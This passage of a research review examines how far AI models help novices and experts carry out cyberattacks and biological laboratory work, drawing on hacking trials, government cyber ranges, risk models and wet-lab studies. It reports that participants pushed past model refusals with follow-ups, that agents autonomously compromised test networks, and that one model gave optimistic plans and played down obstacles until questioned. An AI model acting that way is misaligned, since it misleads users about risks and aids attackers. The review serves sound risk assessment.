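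Random assignment makes this experiment a cleaner test than some earlier ones, such as *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). In that study, 62 Meta employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and the company's Llama 3 model. Because everyone used AI second, improvement from the first hour of practice could be mistaken for uplift from AI.

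In RAND's trial, AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

A real 18-point rise would matter, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. Suppose that, in a hypothetical trial, 15 of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 8 of 40 without it. The difference would be 17.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 37. That result would be compatible both with AI making no difference and with AI nearly tripling the number who finish.

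The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping them consistently on every task. Onboarding could increase the number of people who attempt attacks, an effect that completion rates barely measure.

Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

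Safeguards also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Someone with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studied easier attacks. The researchers designed eight tasks, spanning five ATT&CK tactics, that a "script kiddie" (a low-skill, opportunistic attacker) might realistically attempt. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by mid-2025 models and others with only the internet.

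This study measured how many steps of a task people completed, so it could detect progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss. People with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. They also did better on seven of the eight tasks. If AI made no difference and each task were a coin toss, one group or the other would lead on at least seven tasks about 7% of the time.

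A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (confidence interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with AI-written code would outperform a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% means no difference. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for this method to give a clear answer.

Weaker performers benefited most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that improvement could be regression to the mean if the researchers ranked people by their internet-only results, because people who were unlucky on their first attempt would tend to improve anyway.

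Neither study shows that a 2025 chatbot could take a novice through a difficult attack. Completing an extra step in a short task does no additional harm if the attacker still gets stuck before the end. But both results suggest larger gains for less skilled people on easy tasks. This fits the S-shaped curve if novices were on its steep middle part for the easy tasks and nearly everyone was at the bottom for the harder chains.

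### The same challenges with agents

The results of RAND's trial were already out of date when it was published in May 2026. Participants had almost always failed the harder challenges despite having eight hours to work on them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

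The re-test had no participants or control group, so it was not a human uplift study. Combined with the trial, though, it is strong evidence of capability uplift on these challenges. A person who could not finish a hard chain with a chatbot in 2025 could finish it in 2026 by installing an agent and asking it to do the work.

The re-test used newer models, and the agent linked the steps itself instead of leaving that to a person. People who think orchestration is the main source of uplift would credit the second change, but the re-test can't separate the effects of the two changes. Separating them would take a third group that used the 2026 models as ordinary chatbots.

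In one case, a model found and used progress that a different model had made on the same system, so that run's time and cost understate what the attack would take from scratch. The same thing could happen in a real attack, since a company that only partly cleans up after one intrusion may make the next one cheaper.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. They are more cautious about well-defended companies. The challenge systems were passive, and a test with no defender also leaves out any help AI gives to defence. They call for tests in which people can detect and counter the attack.

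### Practice networks without a security team

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in a row. *The Last Ones* is a 32-step attack on a company network, and *Cooling Tower* is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved results by up to 59%, a gain that required no particular skill from the person running the model.

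In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10. These results were impressive, but the networks were easy targets. The model started with access to the network, and AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts.

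The newest range, *Zero Energy*, is harder. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

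OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved *Zero Energy* in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
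| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Besides applying familiar techniques, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Much of this would count as preparation in a human operation, but the models did it after reaching the target network, much as Claude did for GTG-1002.

Several conditions still separate this test from a live operation.

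| Condition | *The Last Ones* | *Zero Energy* | Well-defended company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network | Partial internal access, no login details | Usually outside |
| Planted route | Yes | No | No |
| Automated defences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security team responding | No | No | Yes |
| What ends an attempt | The test budget | The test budget | Discovery, or the attacker giving up |

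Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) attributes the partial access in *Zero Energy* to a configuration error, which let the models reach more internal systems than AISI intended, as if they were attackers who already had a foothold. The next version will test attacks that start outside the network separately from attacks that start inside it. The range also had no cloud systems, real users or internet access, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

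The lack of a security team matters more, because the models could set off alerts for 15 hours without anyone responding. A company that investigates alerts the same day might have stopped them. But Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruders, and a company that slow would have given either model time to finish. The result is most informative about targets with decent automated controls and nobody monitoring them.

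AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help from the released versions. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. The results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One criterion for that threshold is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from end to end, given only a high-level goal.

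A perfect record on one network does not make a model reliable on others. GPT-6 Astra scored 11 out of 11 on *Zero Energy*, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports much less consistent results on other tests. In a separate set of end-to-end scenarios, which require a model to plan, adapt and recover from failures, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. That is rapid progress from GPT-5.6 Sol's 27%. On another suite, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "Elite".

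### From test results to expected damage

Even a perfect test of success would not reveal how many people will attack, how often, or how much each attack will cost its victim. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine these quantities for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In simplified form:

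Expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

For example, suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The total damage would be $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the total would slightly more than double, to about $41 million.

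The researchers first estimate each factor for a world where AI gives attackers negligible help, using incident data, case studies and expert review. Good data are scarce because attackers rarely publicise failed attacks and victims often keep quiet about successful ones. For most steps of an attack, nobody publishes how often attackers of a given skill succeed against a given kind of defence.

To estimate the effect of AI, they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had full access to a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. They use two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. The method allows estimates for models that don't exist yet, but the experts still have to judge how a model's ability to solve a puzzle would affect a ransomware gang's income. Neither benchmark tests social engineering,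 so the estimates for phishing are only loosely connected to the benchmark tasks.

Human experts made these judgements for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each gave estimates for ten factors at five levels of AI capability, discussed them with the others, and then gave a second set. For the other eight attacks, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer simulation then drew repeatedly from the human or simulated experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

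Where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The results for the other eight attacks might therefore have been much higher with human experts.

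With the best AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose for seven of the nine attacks and fell for top-level state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The two estimates also fell because Claude often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off the very high values and lowered the average.

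No single factor drove the increases across all nine attacks. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed partly to a lack of infrastructure and a greater risk of detection by police. Sceptics of the cost collapse argument give similar reasons. This agreement can't be counted as independent support for them, because the language model simulating the experts may be repeating arguments from its training data.

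The model also leaves out defensive responses that could offset attackers' gains, on the assumption that defenders will adopt AI more slowly than attackers. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. They argue that precise estimates are still useful because experts can see exactly where they disagree.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that controlled trials would be better evidence than expert opinion for some factors. RAND's trial, for instance, is relevant to the probability of success, and its onboarding result to the number of actors. But nobody can run a realistic trial with top state hackers. Trials can also only measure models that already exist, which is a serious limit given how quickly agents overtook RAND's results.

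### Where preparation goes in the calculation

Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's probability of success as in the earlier five-step example, except that each stage's probability is conditional on success at the previous stage. This method is awkward for ATT&CK's two preparation tactics, reconnaissance and resource development, and in some of the nine models they set the probability of both to 100%.

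If an actor cannot prepare at all, the model counts this as fewer attempts rather than a lower chance of success. This is sensible because a criminal with no malware and no list of targets doesn't launch an attack, so every attack that begins has already passed the preparation stages. One round of preparation may also serve a phishing campaign against thousands of people, whereas the later stages succeed or fail separately for each person.

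A stage already at 100% cannot improve. In the invented example below, AI helps a group research its targets and write malware that is harder to detect.

| Stage | Without AI | AI help left in preparation | AI help entered at later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Resource development | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Initial access | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Execution | 40% | 40% | 50% |
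| Exfiltration | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 2% | 2% | 3.75% |

The group gets the same help in the last two columns, but the estimated effect is zero in one and an almost 90% increase in the other. Murray and colleagues recognise the problem and say that the effect of the help should appear in the later stages. Good reconnaissance leads to emails that more people click on, and good resource development leads to malware that gets past more security software.

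That makes the estimators' job difficult. An expert estimating the chance that malware will run on a victim's computer has to remember that AI may have helped write it weeks before. An expert who considers only AI use during the intrusion will underestimate that chance.

Estimates can also be too high. Faster preparation can allow more attempts. If the group in the example ran 30 campaigns a year instead of 20, its expected successes would rise by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.9. But a group can use a saved hour either to work on another campaign or to improve the current one, so an estimator counts the same hours twice by assuming that all the saved time goes to both.

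The researchers added to the difficulty by not asking how AI would change any stage that already had at least an 85% chance of success, which they did to save the experts' time. For a stage that either works or doesn't, skipping the question loses little, because raising its chance from 85% to 100% would raise the overall chance of success by at most 18% in relative terms. But the quality of preparation varies widely, so two groups can both finish their research and one can still end up with a far better list of targets.

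This accounting also affects which stages appear to benefit most. The researchers found that AI contributed most to success at live stages such as initial access, execution and lateral movement. Some of that gain may come from better preparation that the estimators counted at those stages, so the result doesn't show how much AI helps before an operation and how much during it.

Murray and colleagues suggest that future models should represent partial success explicitly. In the example, reconnaissance could be good or poor, with a 15% chance of initial access after good reconnaissance and 5% after poor reconnaissance. If half of the group's reconnaissance is good without AI, the average is 10%, as before. If AI raises the good share to 90%, the average becomes 14% and the whole attack succeeds 2.8% of the time, even if AI doesn't help at any later stage. The calculation would then show that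 the improvement came from reconnaissance. This approach would also require more estimates from experts, who already had to give 50 each per round on a subject about which attackers publish almost nothing.

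## Biology: whether help on paper carries into the laboratory

Risk modellers can only estimate how far better preparation improves the later stages of a cyberattack. In biology, researchers can test the connection directly by giving people a laboratory and measuring what they achieve with and without AI. Peppin and colleagues knew of no such study in 2024. Researchers have since published results from at least three, one of them large. The gains in the laboratory look much smaller than the gains on paper.

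### Novices answering questions

AI models were beating specialists on written biology tests by early 2025. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But such a score measures how a model performs alone on questions that experts wrote. A novice using a model also has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong.

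In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without language models on biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them eight collections of questions and computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

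Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight collections. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the improvement. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Despite this large gain, the novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the work wrong.

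The questions were hard for everyone. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Three other tests had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on two of them. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and outscoring them on these tests doesn't make a novice as capable as an expert in general.

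The results for six of the eight collections also come from ten people, none with a scientific background. They alternated between using AI and using the internet alone from one task to the next. This prevents differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but ten people is a small sample to generalise from.

On the remaining collection, a long virology exercise, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this made the exercise a test of reading the right source rather than finding it. If so, AI may have helped on the other tasks partly by finding information, which would be less useful to someone who already has a good source. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

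Novices were overconfident both with and without AI. When they were completely sure of an answer, those with AI averaged about 45% accuracy, compared with 35% for those without it. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a written test because they can waste days of work.

### Trained biologists writing a protocol

People with training also write better plans with AI. For the system card of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence to spend 16 hours writing a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

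The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found the Mythos Preview group's protocols significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

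The groups were small, so the differences between models are uncertain. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may have had little to do with the models.

How much the improvement matters depends on whether people correct the protocol as they work. If they followed it exactly, a protocol with four fatal errors would fail as surely as one with seven. But someone in a laboratory can notice that a step has failed and change the plan, which is easier with four errors to find than with seven. Anthropic also warns of a "protocol-to-execution gap", because the procedure would be difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol.

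### Novices at the bench

The best evidence on execution comes from a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group had internet access with AI tools blocked, and the other had internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

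Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, where the researchers gave them goals but no technical guidance. Assessors judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from. The five tasks used low-risk materials and together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core workflow: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus.

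| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it, which gives no sign of a benefit from AI on this measure. A one-sided test for a benefit gave a P value of 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

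The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also ran a separate analysis of people who attended at least 35 sessions. In that group, 80% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). However, people may have dropped out because of how their work was going, and comparing several tasks in more than one way raises the odds of finding a significant result by chance.

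AI also seems to have made people faster at cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. This is throughput uplift for the people who would have succeeded anyway. The groups' speed did not differ significantly on the other tasks.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not separate tests, because someone who gives up at the start also misses every later step. An early lead can therefore be counted many times. The AI group was more likely to start tasks, which resembles the "onboarding" uplift that RAND found among novice hackers.

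AI can raise success at individual tasks without producing more people who complete them all. In the internet group, about 14 people succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about two people would have managed both, but at least five did. In the AI group, about 12 succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production. Two would have been expected to manage both, but at least four did. This resembles the earlier example of a talented minority who can pass every step. Part of the link between the tasks comes from dropouts, who counted as failing everything they hadn't finished, and the numbers are too small to measure the link well.

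### How large an effect the trial allows

Only nine people completed the core workflow, so the comparison between the groups is very uncertain. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more completions in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would complete the workflow without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit.

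To get a better estimate, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related but not identical, and that some participants are generally more able than others. Results for cell culture, where many people succeeded, could therefore help to estimate the effect on tasks where few did. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

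As an invented example, suppose that 20% of novices would succeed at a similar task with only the internet. A 1.42-fold effect would raise that to 28%. At the bottom of the interval, AI would lower it to 15%, and at the top it would raise it to 52%. The interval therefore includes both no effect and a doubling of the success rate. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, and an effect above 2.6-fold is much less likely.

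The combined estimate also depends on whether the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimate for another. The good result on cell culture raises the estimate for cloning, where the AI group did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues chose the model after seeing how few people had succeeded, although other versions gave similar overall estimates. For completion of the core workflow, the model's estimate is slightly lower, at 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

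Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the trial's likely results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% would complete the workflow without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were much too high, but the forecast implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio is just inside the model's interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that the forecasters underestimated the difficulty of the work than that they overestimated the proportional effect of AI.

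For the written tests, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to an improvement of about 2.4 to 5.3 times, starting from 5% accuracy. This barely overlaps with the laboratory interval for a typical task, which ends at 2.62. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The difference between the written and laboratory results is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two studies had different tasks, participants and scoring.

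### Two small laboratory pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work attempted a common three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

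A difference this large could easily arise by chance in such a small group. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish, at least three of the four would be in the AI group about 26% of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, which makes four with AI and two without, although the paper contradicts its own count by reporting three without. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap because more of the internet group ran into trouble.

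AI did not always save these participants time. Some complained that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed their work. Volunteers using an earlier version with vision and speech repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes another pilot, from 2024, in which eight people attempted fairly basic laboratory tasks. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for AI to help. Active Site had the opposite problem, because nearly everyone failed its core workflow.

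### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

Zhang and colleagues gave their participants much the same models as Hong and colleagues did, so the age of the models cannot explain why AI helped more on paper than in the laboratory. The usual explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see the work done.

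The results for individual tasks do not fit this explanation very well. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor and have to judge the health of cells by eye. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and the AI group had its largest lead on this task. AI gave no apparent benefit in cloning, where much of the difficulty was in analysing sequences and choosing the right materials, which depend on knowledge that people can write down. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

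Inaccurate advice seems to have been a large part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Anthropic had already suggested, based on its small pilot, that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people thought.

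More accurate models can help people who fail because of bad advice, but they may do much less for people with poor manual technique. None of these studies cleanly separates the two causes of failure. Adding a third group that follows a correct protocol written by experts would help, because that group's failures would be mostly practical.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%, so the novices evidently failed to get good answers or didn't trust them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images could have shown the model what was happening at the bench.

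The AI group did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts per person per day, and everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users did better at cell culture. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the researchers did not assign people to use AI more or less. People whose work was going badly may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit.

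Poor use and poor advice are also connected, because a novice may not notice a bad suggestion, while an expert can reject it and ask a more precise question. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Whether newer models would change the result

Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND show that the accuracy of models' advice rose from mid-2025 to 2026. A newer model chose the right materials and method where an older one had chosen the wrong ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

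If bad advice held the 2025 participants back, repeating the trial with newer models could produce a very different result. Cloning would be the most interesting task to repeat, because the older models' help seems to have been most clearly inadequate there. Models that interpret images and failed experiments more accurately could also help people recover from mistakes, which a good initial plan cannot do by itself.

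However, these newer results come from tests of models alone, not of novices working in a laboratory. High scores in early 2025 had also made large laboratory gains seem likely, but the trial did not find them. The cyber experiments are only a partial guide, because a coding agent could take over the hacking challenges that RAND's participants had failed to solve, while a model on a laptop cannot do a novice's pipetting.

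Active Site has said it will repeat and refine its trial. Until somebody publishes a new trial on this scale, the 1.42-fold estimate is best read as a measurement of novices using mid-2025 models. Current models may help more than that, but the estimate is not evidence that they do. The participants also started with a working laboratory, so the results do not reflect the difficulty of setting one up.

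### The missing evidence on experienced users

If the S-shaped curve described earlier is right, someone with relevant training has more to gain from AI than a novice does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also notes that uplift may depend on what users already know.

The same proportional effect would add more percentage points for a trained biologist than for a novice. If AI made completion of the core workflow 1.32 times as likely, a novice's chance would rise from 6.6% to 8.7%, a gain of about two points. A trained biologist who started with a 40% chance would rise to 53%, a gain of 13 points. But the proportional effect may not be the same for both. It could be smaller for trained biologists because they already know much of what AI could explain, or larger because they can ask better questions and catch more mistakes.

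Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people are also worse at noticing errors outside their own field. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that users who knew how to challenge Claude Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The model tended to present optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until someone questioned it.

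Two exercises suggest that AI can close much of the gap between specialists and other trained biologists, at least on paper. In June 2026, Anthropic described an exercise in which six biologists, three of whom specialized in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility.

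Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Assuming eight-hour days, that would make the teams about 36 times as fast with AI. But no team worked without AI, so the baseline is the graders' guess. The exercise compares specialists with non-specialists when both have AI, so it can't measure how much AI helped either group.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better than the non-specialists. Graders still could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing technical details, including a trade-off that the model had not mentioned. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so a change in the order is not surprising. Neither exercise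 involved a laboratory experiment.

The gap between paper and bench also seems to exist for trained scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Their training should make tacit knowledge less of an obstacle, so the smaller gain at the bench may have other causes, such as the time experiments take or models' inability to do physical work. However, the report studied how researchers use AI and was not a controlled comparison of their results with and without it.

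No published trial seems yet to have randomly given or denied AI to trained biologists and measured their success in the laboratory. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped run the Active Site trial, calls for pilots of expert studies now and warns that these studies will be much harder to design. Experts might find the novice tasks too easy for AI to make a visible difference, while harder tasks could take months and raise more serious safety concerns. Active Site names PhD students as one group its method could cover next.

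## Biology: organisation, access and delivery as limits

Everyone in the Active Site trial had a working laboratory, suitable materials and a legitimate reason to be there. A group planning an attack has to arrange all of that itself, usually in secret, and keep its members working together for years. Past weapons programmes give some idea of whether better preparation would have been enough.

### Aum Shinrikyo

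The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is best known for its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. Before that, it had tried for years to make biological weapons, without any known casualties. The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders.

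Aum Shinrikyo had ample money for its biological weapons programme. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but had no practised skill in the kind of work the cult was attempting. The cult also began large-scale work without evidence that the earlier stages had succeeded.

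Fear of the police also disrupted the cult's biological work. In 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992.

Aum looks like a group that could have benefited from help with preparation, since it had money and persistence but poor technical judgement. Bleek thinks its failures had as much to do with bungling as with the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept. A competent adviser, human or AI, might have told the leaders early that the work was failing, but they would still have had to listen, and the cult had a short attention span and little patience for technical problems.

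Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if one cause had not stopped the cult, another probably would have. This makes it hard to say which stage was the bottleneck, because outsiders can see the first obstacle that defeated the group, but a later one might have been harder. For example, Bleek describes delivery as a significant hurdle that popular discussion often overlooks, but Aum had probably failed before delivery mattered.

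### State programmes

Most governments were also disappointed by their bioweapons programmes, although they had far more expertise than Aum. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that bioweapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that results rarely match expectations however much a programme spends. In an earlier article with the same title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee success, because so much depends on how a programme organises and manages its work.

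Her book compares Aum with the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews it and includes her reply. She writes that the Soviet programme started 20 years before the American one, but by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same. The Soviet programme then expanded enormously for two decades and still did not reach its goal of producing genetically engineered weapons. The Americans built a complete research, production and testing capability over almost three decades, but never produced a weapon that suited their armed forces.

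Four causes of failure recur in these histories. The last column is an inference about what better planning, with or without AI, might have changed.

| Cause | Examples | Likely effect of a better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The Soviet programme went underground after a 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, which raised costs and harmed the science | Small, because staff still could not share what they learned |
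| Turnover and relocation | American and Soviet teams suffered delays and repeated failures when work moved between sites; Aum lost skills when it moved out of Tokyo | Some, though written records leave out practised skill |
| Poor management | Soviet staff falsified results; South Africa's director diverted resources for personal gain | Small, unless the leaders followed it |
| Lack of practised skill | Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists | Uncertain, as in the laboratory trials |

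Two examples in the reviews show how much skill can be missing from the written record. One controversial virology experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the published paper was only eight pages long. Outside biology, the American government struggled to reproduce a foam used on Trident missile warheads after specialists had retired, even though it had made the material before.

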